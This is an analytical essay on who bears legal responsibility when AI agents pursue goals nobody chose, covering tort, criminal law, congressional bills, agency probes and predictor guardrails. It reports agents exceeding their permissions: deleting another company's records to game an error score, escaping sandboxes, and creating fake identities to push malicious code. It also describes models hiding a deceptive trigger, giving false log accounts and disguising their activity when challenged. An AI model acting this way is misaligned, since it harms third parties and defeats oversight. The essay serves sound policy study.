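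Setting a goal and letting an agent choose how to reach it is like hiring an independent contractor. Customers are generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so responsibility would tend to fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without suitable limits. In the clean-up, that would be the retailer, because it deployed the agent and gave it permission to delete files.

An agent that abandons its task resembles an employee on a *frolic*, the legal term for a substantial departure from the job. The employer is not liable for harm the employee causes on a frolic. When an agent does this, Yao would release the user from liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

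To separate a frolic from a badly chosen method, a court would examine the log of the agent's actions and ask four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Did the harmful step fall within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk without asking for confirmation?

The break-in shows how hard the question about connected steps could be. The log might show the agent looking for the cause of the errors, finding the supplier's records and deleting them to bring the error count to zero. The developer would call that an unauthorised way of doing the retailer's task. The retailer would say the agent had dropped the task and was pursuing a score. The log fits both descriptions, but the supplier would have to find someone who had been careless if the developer's description were accepted, and would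 not if the retailer's were.

The court would in effect be asking what the agent's goal was. Højmark and colleagues could distinguish between a model's possible goals only by training two copies of it with opposite beliefs about the grader, and few courts could repeat that for a single accident. The log may also contain false statements by the agent, as some transcripts from the July intrusion did. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor logs, but that does not help when the logs are complete and the agent's account in them is false.

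The confirmation question is more useful because a court could check whether an approval step existed without settling why the agent acted. In both versions, the agent deleted another company's records without asking anyone. Yao proposes a standard of care under which agents must describe any irreversible, costly or legally significant action and get approval for it. Coding agents already ask permission for many technical steps, such as running commands.

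### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities, such as blasting with explosives, are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts generally reserve this rule for uncommon activities that create a high risk of physical harm despite reasonable care. An agent that tidies files meets neither condition. The supplier would have a slightly better argument if a developer had been testing a hacking model without safeguards, but lost records are still not a physical injury.

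The case for extending strict liability to AI depends partly on how hard it is to trace a harmful act to one person's decision. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) say modern agents have *fluid agency*, meaning that their behaviour is partly random, develops through interaction with the user and adapts to new settings. As a result, the user has less control over the agent and the developer is less able to foresee what it will do. Mukherjee and Chang think courts should stop trying to separate human from machine contributions in such cases, and they propose strict liability or no-fault schemes for companies or whole sectors.

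Suppose the agent had worked for the retailer for a year before the break-in, and staff had praised it whenever a report came back with no errors. Its notes from earlier sessions contain advice on satisfying the checker. The developer's training and the staff's habits both contributed to the break-in, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The argument is strong here but much weaker in the clean-up, where a written permission shows who made the decision that mattered.

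In *Operational Agency*, published a few weeks later, Mukherjee and Chang offer courts a less drastic option. Courts would use an AI system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care people took. They would then trace responsibility back to developers, deployers and users. In the break-in, the safety features would be the most useful evidence because an investigator can examine them directly, while goal-directedness is much harder to measure.

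The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for strict liability on the ground that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the records of design, training and safety decisions are inside the developers' labs. It also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or repair the model. Its model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. Because the bill covers only catastrophic harm, it would probably not help a supplier that had lost its records.

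A draft federal bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, might make AI developers liable for harm that no human chose. The bill would make it easier for people to sue a developer they have no contract with, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

Under strict liability, the retailer in the earlier example would have to pay for every such loss. A 2% risk would then cost it an expected $200,000, so it would have reason to spend $100,000 on the barrier. At 0.01%, the expected cost would be $1,000 and it would not build one. The Hand formula requires the same precautions, but under strict liability the retailer would have to compensate the supplier in both cases. The retailer would also have to estimate the probability itself instead of arguing afterwards about how to describe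 it.

But a company cannot pay more than it has, and insurers struggle to price a risk that nobody can estimate. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all unless they had practical ways to manage and insure against it. The effect also depends on which company is liable. Strict liability for the retailer would encourage it to limit the agent's permissions, but the developer would have a direct reason to change the training only if it were strictly liable itself.

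### Crimes without a criminal

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation or intentionally damage one. Someone who deliberately used an agent to break into a server could be guilty, just as they could with any other tool.

Nobody commits that crime in the clean-up, because the agent had permission to use the shared storage and the retailer did not mean to destroy anything of value. In the break-in, an employee who had done what the agent did would probably have committed a crime, but no employee intended it and the agent cannot have criminal intent. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent's act might amount to a crime if a person had done it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This describes the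 criminal law fairly well, but it is too broad for civil claims, since the supplier might still win a negligence claim.

An agent could involve people who know nothing about its plan. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines agents that hire humans through freelancing websites. The agent in the break-in might pay a freelancer to log in to the supplier's server and delete "old files". If the freelancer believed the job was legitimate, nobody in the chain would have had criminal intent.

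Krook would make users and the people whom agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would punish anyone who knowingly gets around an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. These proposals would close much of the gap, but they have serious drawbacks. The retailer could be criminally convicted for something it neither wanted nor knew about, and each newly published incident would add to the risks that count as common knowledge.

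Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed narrower offences. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent it.

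The retailer would probably be safe under this bill because it did not know what the agent would do. The developer might not be, since most capable coding models have some ability to hack. The developer's liability thus depends on what it knew about the agent's abilities, not on the agent's goal, and developers can test abilities far more reliably than goals. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Critics could fairly object that prison is a harsh penalty for carelessness, particularly while nobody has settled which safeguards are reasonable.

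### Making the agent itself pay

These rules all depend on finding a person or company behind the agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think in *How to Count AIs* that this will not be enough. They imagine a user who approves an app's offer to speed up the home internet connection. A group of agents from several companies then connects the house to nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can establish which one made the decision.

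Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for the law. *Thin identification* connects an agent's act to the human behind it. The supplier in the break-in would need this before it could sue anyone, because its server logs might show only a valid password. *Thick identification* picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that a penalty can affect its later behaviour. Arbel and colleagues consider thick identification necessary because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, and a capable agent will sometimes cause harm without telling anyone if that serves its goal.

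One proposal is a new kind of legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and each of its acts would need a digital certificate that traced it to the owners. Its proponents expect the AI systems in charge to avoid harm that would lead to expensive damages, since almost any goal requires money and computing power.

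The certificates would be useful in both versions, although an agent that broke into a server could omit its certificate. The incentive is more doubtful. An agent running a long-lasting company might protect its funds, but the agent in the break-in was trying to get a high score on one report and might not exist by the time a court ruled. In the July intrusion, so many agents worked together that a court would also struggle to say how many actors there were or whose funds to take.

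Krook also considers holding AI agents themselves criminally responsible but rejects the idea as impractical. An A-corp would have property that a court could seize, but perhaps not much. If the retailer ran its agent through an A-corp with $50,000 in the bank, the supplier could recover only a small part of its $10 million from the A-corp and would have to sue the owners for the rest. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners could be responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so the court would again have to decide whether the right figure was 2% or 0.01%.

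## Bills in Congress that target dangerous traits

Liability for an AI agent's actions often depends on what a company could have foreseen. Congress could avoid much of the argument over foreseeability by regulating what an AI system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw systems with certain traits. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit powerful models to federal testing, and the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act would fund research on detecting AI systems that form their own goals. None of these bills is law, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them when a new Congress meets in January.

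### What the superintelligence ban covers

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the ban on 3 September 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face, and unveiled the bill 20 days later. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. A system would be illegal if it met either of them:

- it shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, capabilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks;
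- it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people, but under the first definition a system need only match them. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so if Brockman is right, the bill could outlaw a model already on sale. A developer could also break the law because of abilities that others could add to its model with a better harness or some fine-tuning.

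The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a libertarian magazine's article criticizing the bill. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

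Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, inside or outside a company. The ban would therefore cover the research model behind most of the July attack. California's reporting law and the EU's AI Act are hard to apply to that model because OpenAI never planned to release it.

The bill would halt development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing such a system and get its approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies that did would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death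 penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

### Federal testing and public research

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It has one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. The Senate sent it to committee that day and has taken no action on it since. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as California's. According to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights.

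The tests would include blind evaluations and attempts to break a model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those attackers use. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding abilities, whether or not anyone intended the behaviour.

A developer that refused to take part in the tests, or deployed a model without doing so, would pay at least $1 million a day. Holding out for 90 days would cost at least $90 million, far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation in California. But S. 2938 would not require a model to pass the tests. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model schemes, and release the model anyway. The department would recommend ways to contain such models and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent rules, which might include licensing. Congress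 would have to pass another law before a bad result could block a release.

S. 2938 defines deployment as releasing a system from the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights, so internal use does not count. The duty to take part in testing could still apply to an unreleased model, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who starts a training run above the threshold.

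Representative Brad Sherman's bill is the only one aimed specifically at emergent goal-directedness. Sherman distinguishes AI as a tool in human hands from AI as a "creature" with its own objectives, and his bill concerns only the second. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a document from his office, describes research grants and a programme at NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop ways to monitor for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and independent goals in AI systems. It mentions no duties or penalties for developers.

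Sherman's office says virtually nobody is researching this, but that overlooks the experiments on reward-seeking and emergent misalignment. Public money could still help, because outsiders could not have measured reward-seeking in o3 without OpenAI's cooperation. Self-awareness is a less useful target than unintended goals, because a model can steer persistently towards an outcome without being self-aware.

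### When nobody intended the trait

Suppose a company trains a coding model and the model learns to deceive the people supervising it, although nobody at the company wanted this. The company's legal position would depend on what it knew and did:

- *Knowing violation.* Staff discover the deception during testing, and the company goes on using the model.
- *Careless failure to test.* The company skips the tests for deception that its competitors run.
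- *Unforeseeable result.* The company runs every known test and finds nothing, because the model deceives people only when a certain phrase appears in its instructions.

The last case is realistic, because Betley and colleagues trained a model with just such a hidden trigger.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | S. 2938 | Sherman's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowing violation** | Crime, with up to 20 years in prison | No penalty if the company takes part in federal testing | No penalty |
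| **Careless failure to test** | Crime if the company was reckless | At least $1 million a day for avoiding federal tests, but nothing for skipping its own | No penalty |
| **Unforeseeable result** | Probably no crime until the company finds out, but the model is still illegal | No penalty if the company takes part in federal testing | No penalty |

The ban's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, a reckless person usually knows about a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. A start-up that had never considered deception might be only negligent. A leading developer could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk after the summer of 2026, so if it skipped the tests to save time, a prosecutor would have a good case for recklessness. Hawley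 and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would go further on hacking by also covering developers that should have known about the danger.

Even a careful company would have to decide how much testing is enough. If the coding model deceived someone in one conversation out of every 1,000, the chance of missing this in 300 test conversations would be

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

With 3,000 conversations, it would fall to about 5%. Without an official standard, a jury would have to decide whether stopping at 300 was reckless. The standardised tests in S. 2938 could provide that standard, so the two bills would work better together than separately. Neither 300 nor 3,000 conversations would be likely to reveal a trait triggered by an unknown phrase.

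If the trait was unforeseeable, the company would be safe from prosecution only until its staff found it. Keeping the model after that would be a knowing violation. The new department could supervise the trait's removal, which suggests that the sponsors expected some developers to find and correct dangerous abilities. But a developer may only appear to have removed a trait, as happened when MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model safety training.

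This arrangement could discourage testing, because a company that found deception would have to report that it possessed an illegal system, while one that tested less might never know. The threat of prosecution for recklessness reduces this incentive but does not remove it, since a company could test enough to seem responsible and stop before it found anything. The sponsors' summary does not mention any protection for developers that report themselves. Congress could protect developers that test to an official standard, report a banned trait promptly and stop using the model.

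It is less clear when a company would have to dissolve. Sanders and Casar describe penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. A company whose model acquired a trait by accident could argue that it had not attempted to do either. If a court rejected that argument, a single training accident could force the company to dissolve.

### Whether intent should matter

Supporters of the ban say a system people cannot control is dangerous whatever its makers wanted. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders' office, cites cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other companies while acting outside their intended functions. It also quotes earlier promises by all three companies to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and says none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. Some current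 employees of AI companies endorse the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

A rule about traits is also easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove what goal a model was pursuing or where that goal came from, which the available methods can seldom establish. For example, a regulator could order a company to turn off a model that subverted shutdown commands without first determining whether it was misaligned, badly instructed or copying something in its training data.

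Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison supports part of the bill. A health inspector can close a truck that serves contaminated food even if the cook was careful, because customers would get just as ill. But imprisoning the cook would usually require evidence that the cook knew about the danger or ignored it. Similarly, the danger of an unintended trait is a good reason to stop the model's use, but it does not by itself justify punishing the people who trained it.

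The sponsors compare the prison sentences they propose with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison works poorly for emergent traits, since nobody makes a nuclear weapon by accident. It does fit a company that continues its work after learning what its model can do.

### Models that already have the traits

Critics say the ban would outlaw AI systems in use today. The magazine Reason bases this claim on the sponsors' press release, which says current models can bypass restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both are precursor traits under the bill. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether this use of AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the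 bill also covers systems that automate it.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which makes it harder for supporters to argue that the bill is meant to reach today's most dangerous models. The ability to deceive humans is an especially broad trait, since almost any model that can write a convincing short story can also write a convincing lie.

A ban on *capacity* therefore covers too much. It would treat Højmark and colleagues' two copies of the late o3 checkpoint alike because they had the same skills, even though they differed in how often they broke a promise. A ban on *tendency* could separate them, but it would be hard to enforce because the same model might pass or fail depending on what it believed about its grader.

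Whether a law bans the capacity to deceive or the tendency to deceive also affects how often violations would be accidental. Every leading developer knows that its models are able to deceive people, so nearly all of them would knowingly violate a capacity ban from the first day. Under a tendency ban, a developer could violate the law without knowing it, so the law would need a way to deal with honest mistakes.

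Unless the new department made an exception, the ban on possession would also slow the safety research needed to detect deceptive models, because researchers could risk prison for keeping one to study.

Some people who want stricter regulation also oppose the bill or have reservations. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but considers a permanent ban by the United States alone excessive. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would not depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

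### Narrower proposals

Newer proposals limit the ban or tie the rules to the scale of possible harm. On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute proposed the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. Testing before use could cover internal use, which S. 2938's deployment rule leaves out.

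Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. These thresholds are similar to California's. The bill would not cover a developer whose model told harmless lies, but it could also fail to cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

Casar now wants a "skinny bill", which he thinks might attract Republican support, against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which Reason notes uses the term only once and never defines it. If the term were properly defined, developers would be less likely to break this ban unknowingly than a ban on deception. A model may learn to deceive without anyone noticing, but to build its successor it usually needs computing power and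 access to a company's research systems, which someone at the company has to provide.

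## Proposals to measure and limit agency itself

The bills in Congress single out particular abilities, such as deceiving people or improving AI systems. Some researchers instead want regulators to measure and limit *agency*, the extent to which a system pursues goals on its own. Others want companies to stop building general-purpose agents. Either policy could apply to a model regardless of who, if anyone, chose its goals, but nobody has yet measured agency well enough to enforce a limit on it.

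### An adjustable dial for agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to separate agency from intelligence. Most tests of agents count completed tasks, so a model can score well because it is clever, because it needs little help, or both. Boddy and Joseph would measure three other things:

- *preference rigidity*, or how consistently a system sticks to the same preferences whatever the task requires;
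- *independent operation*, or how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without stopping to ask;
- *goal persistence*, or how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approach fails.

Suppose an agent is booking a flight. A rigid agent picks its usual airline even though the user cares only about price. An independent one guesses the departure airport. A persistent one tries another website when the first rejects the payment.

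An earlier paper, *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023), judged agency from conversation. It rated a model that asked for a blue chair as showing strong intention, and one that accepted its partner's choice as showing none. A deceptive model could appear to have little agency by choosing its words carefully, so Boddy and Joseph would look at the model's internal activity, which they expect to be harder to fake.

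As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total separates one kind of example from another, such as agents that keep trying and agents that give up.

A second probe would change the activity. The operator picks a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and the software adds a correction:

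new activity = old activity + α × v

Here v is the direction associated with a property such as persistence, and α sets the size of the correction. The software adjusts α until the first probe's reading matches the target. Boddy and Joseph call this an "agency slider" and compare it to a volume dial.

### What a regulator would still need

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and acknowledge that their approach needs testing. They rely on earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

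That is encouraging, but agency is probably harder to measure. A model can guess a user's age from one message, but persistence appears only over many steps and also depends on the harness, which may limit how often an agent can try. Independent operation depends on the harness even more, because a permission setting can make any agent ask before it buys something. A probe inside the model could miss the effect of that setting.

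The slider could also appear to work when it didn't. If the examples of persistent agents used to train the probe were all longer than the other examples, the probe might measure length rather than persistence. The software would then lower the probe's reading without making the agent any less persistent.

Comparing companies would also be difficult. One unit on the slider stands for one standard deviation of the probe's readings on a set of calibration tasks. The more a model's readings vary, the larger the change that unit represents, so the same legal limit could impose different requirements on two developers.

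Before relying on these scores, a regulator would need to know whether they predict behaviour in unfamiliar tasks and harnesses, how often they are wrong, and whether a developer could train a model to fool the probe. Even a perfectly accurate score would not identify the goal, so it might not distinguish Højmark and colleagues' two copies of the late o3 checkpoint.

### Tests, limits, insurance and ceilings

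Boddy and Joseph propose four uses for a working measure of agency.

| Tool | How it would work | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests | Before release, developers show that an agent stays controllable under attack, as in a car's crash test | A score that predicts behaviour |
| Limits by domain | Sensitive fields have lower maximum scores | Evidence of the level at which agents become dangerous in each field |
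| Insurance | Agents with high scores cost more to insure unless they have safeguards | Records linking scores to losses |
| Ceilings | Developers must stop developing or deploying a system above a maximum score | An agreed maximum and a way to score models during training |

Insurance could discourage high levels of agency without a regulator having to set a limit. Suppose an agent with a high agency score has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and one with a low score has a 0.5% chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the annual premiums would be $200,000 and $50,000, so a retailer would save $150,000 a year by choosing the second agent. Insurers once encouraged carmakers to fit airbags, but they had data on road accidents. They have no comparable data for agency scores, because nobody has produced the scores.

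Limits by domain also look harder to set since the July attack on Hugging Face. Boddy and Joseph suggested that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, for reliability. OpenAI later identified persistence on tasks that seemed impossible as one of the causes of the attack.

A ceiling would treat deliberately and accidentally persistent agents alike, which makes sense because both could do the same damage. The tests should differ, though, because an inspector can learn a lot about a deliberately built agent from its instructions and permissions, but no document describes a tendency that nobody chose. Probes would therefore be most useful for emergent goal-directedness. Of the four tools, only the ceiling expressly covers models still in development.

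### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that developers turn away from general-purpose agents and build a powerful system that only explains and predicts. They argue that developers cannot specify goals precisely, and that an agent with almost any goal may find self-preservation and power useful. They recommend precaution because a catastrophe could be irreversible, even though nobody knows how likely one is.

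Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that only estimates which label fits a picture has no such preference. They think removing any one pillar would prevent most loss of control.

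The proposed *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would average their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. If two equally good theories disagreed completely about whether an action is harmful, the system would report a 50% chance of harm. An ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and report near certainty.

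The system would also distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so it could explain why people express fear or ambition without imitating them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the design. The training method never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers to cause serious harm.

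Without coordination, independent errors are unlikely to produce every wrong answer a plot would need. If, for illustration, a plot needed 20 particular wrong answers, and each had a one-in-ten chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a single gap in the training data could make many answers wrong together, and the proof does not establish that the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard. The paper also sets out requirements for sorting claims from facts but no finished method for doing it. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

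### Using a predictor to check agents

A Scientist AI could also act as a *guardrail* that checks another system's actions before they take effect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and separate software compares them with safety limits.

In Bengio and Richardson's version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. If installing the patch carried a 2% risk and leaving it out a 0.5% risk, the difference in log-odds would be

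ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.005 / 0.995) ≈ 1.4

With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block the patch. But if the risk were already 10% and the patch raised it to 12%, the difference would be only about 0.2, so the patch would pass even though it added more percentage points of risk than in the first case. Someone would still have to decide which increases are acceptable.

According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), such a guardrail could work with any agent "regardless of how it was built". A check on actions should work this way, because a harmful command needs blocking whether it comes from a user's instruction or an unintended goal. But the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find a way around it. In the short term, Bengio and Cohen plan to adapt existing language models, which could share some of the faults they are supposed to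 catch.

The predictor itself addresses only the pathway of unintended goals. It is meant to have no unplanned goals, and any agency a product needs goes into separate code that people can inspect. This would move systems out of the column for goals that nobody designed, in the scheme that sorts cases by who designed the autonomy and the goal. A criminal could still deliberately write the separate code to do harm.

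### How a non-agent could become an agent

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and including the result in the next question. A harness runs essentially the same loop around a language model. Bengio and Cohen acknowledge the danger and suggest laws, treaties and a second Scientist AI to check the questions and answers. LawZero is itself researching agents that use its predictor.

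Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. A forecast of 90% leads customers to withdraw their money, and the bank probably fails. With a forecast of 2%, they leave their money there and the bank probably survives. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so training the system only for accuracy might leave open which one it publishes, and therefore whether the bank fails.

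Bengio and Cohen propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. That question can have a single answer, but it may be less useful to someone who plans to publish the forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes having the system report a set of values so that it never has to pick one.

A hidden goal might also enter through one of the system's theories. Bengio and Cohen think this is unlikely because a goal would make a theory longer, and each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial weight. They still call for more research, since a theory containing a goal could make up for that penalty if it explained the data better.

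### Competition between tools and agents

Even a safe non-agent may lose in the market. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known argument that agents will outcompete tools. Chai and Railton point out, for example, that a driverless taxi would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action, and that it cannot consult anyone in the instant before a collision.

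Bengio and Cohen reply that much valuable work does not need an agent. A Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between theories, and people could carry them out. They also accept that narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, may be safe enough if their abilities are limited and they have a guardrail.

The reply is plausible for science but weaker for current commercial products. Millions of people have set up Muse accounts because they want an agent to do things for them, and a system that only estimated probabilities would leave them to do those things themselves. A ban is possible despite competition, since a law can change which products are profitable, but competition gives companies a strong reason to resist the law or move elsewhere.

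Mitchell and colleagues take a middle position in a 2025 paper that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite. They oppose *fully autonomous* agents, which can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set, but accept agents over which people keep some control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system is well aligned, has limited abilities and can affect only a contained environment.

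This rule suits deliberately built agents, because a company decides how much freedom to give them. It is harder to apply to an agent that takes more freedom than it was given. OpenAI had confined its agents to sandboxes in July, so under a rule based on permitted autonomy they would have counted as limited. A rule based on their capabilities would have covered them, but OpenAI learned how much they could do only by running them.

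### Profiles instead of a single score

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose giving each system a profile of four scores, each from 0 to 5: autonomy; efficacy, or the power to affect its surroundings; goal complexity, or how well it can break down and balance difficult aims; and generality, or the range of tasks it can do. They published a version of the framework in *Nature* in August 2026 with the same four example systems as the 2025 version, according to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026). The 2025 scores for two of those systems show why one overall number could mislead.

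| | ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | Waymo's driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | 2: writes answers by itself, but a person starts each task and checks the result | 4: drives itself, with remote help in unusual cases |
| **Efficacy** | 2: affects the world through the people who read its answers | 4: acts directly on the road, often irreversibly |
| **Goal complexity** | 3: handles complicated requests but struggles to divide up harder ones | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort |
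| **Generality** | 3: does many kinds of language task | 2: handles driving and navigation |

The car scores higher on everything except generality. It needs constant monitoring and a way to override it because it acts autonomously, and thorough safety checks because of its physical power. The chatbot can do less damage directly, but people may use it in ways its developer never considered. Complex goals also make testing harder. A tester can compare a summary with one written by a person, but has no equally simple check for a long plan that balances several aims.

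Profiles change when a developer adds tools or memory, or when a user puts the system to a new use. For example, a dot's efficacy would rise if its owner connected a bank account.

The July intrusion is harder to score under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. An agent with an intermediate level of impact scores 2 for efficacy in a simulated environment and 4 in a physical one, but the scheme has no separate category for the internet, where an agent can do real damage without acting physically. OpenAI's agents clearly needed a higher score once they left their sandboxes, though nobody at OpenAI had chosen to raise it. A profile based on the intended set-up would have understated their efficacy during the intrusion.

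Profiles contain little information about where a goal came from. Only the highest level of goal complexity covers systems that generate their own goals without limit, and a system can acquire a simple unintended goal long before it reaches that level. This hardly matters for deciding how closely to supervise a system. But a regulator that wants to prevent a failure from recurring in the next model needs to know whether to change the training or the instructions, so it would have to record the goal's origin separately.

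### Agency in law

A profile measures how much agency a system has, whereas Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency by type. Agency may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie calls three of them conventional, three contested and two controversial.

The law conventionally recognizes individual human legal agents, such as an adult who signs a contract, and collective non-human ones, such as corporations. An AI system with legal agency of its own would be an individual non-human legal agent, which is controversial. Fourie argues that courts could consider legal agency for AI without settling whether a machine can be moral, because the law already lets corporations own property and face lawsuits without first deciding whether they have minds.

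One of Fourie's examples is a security test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model before its release. The model pursued its assigned goal using methods that nobody had told it to use. It researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

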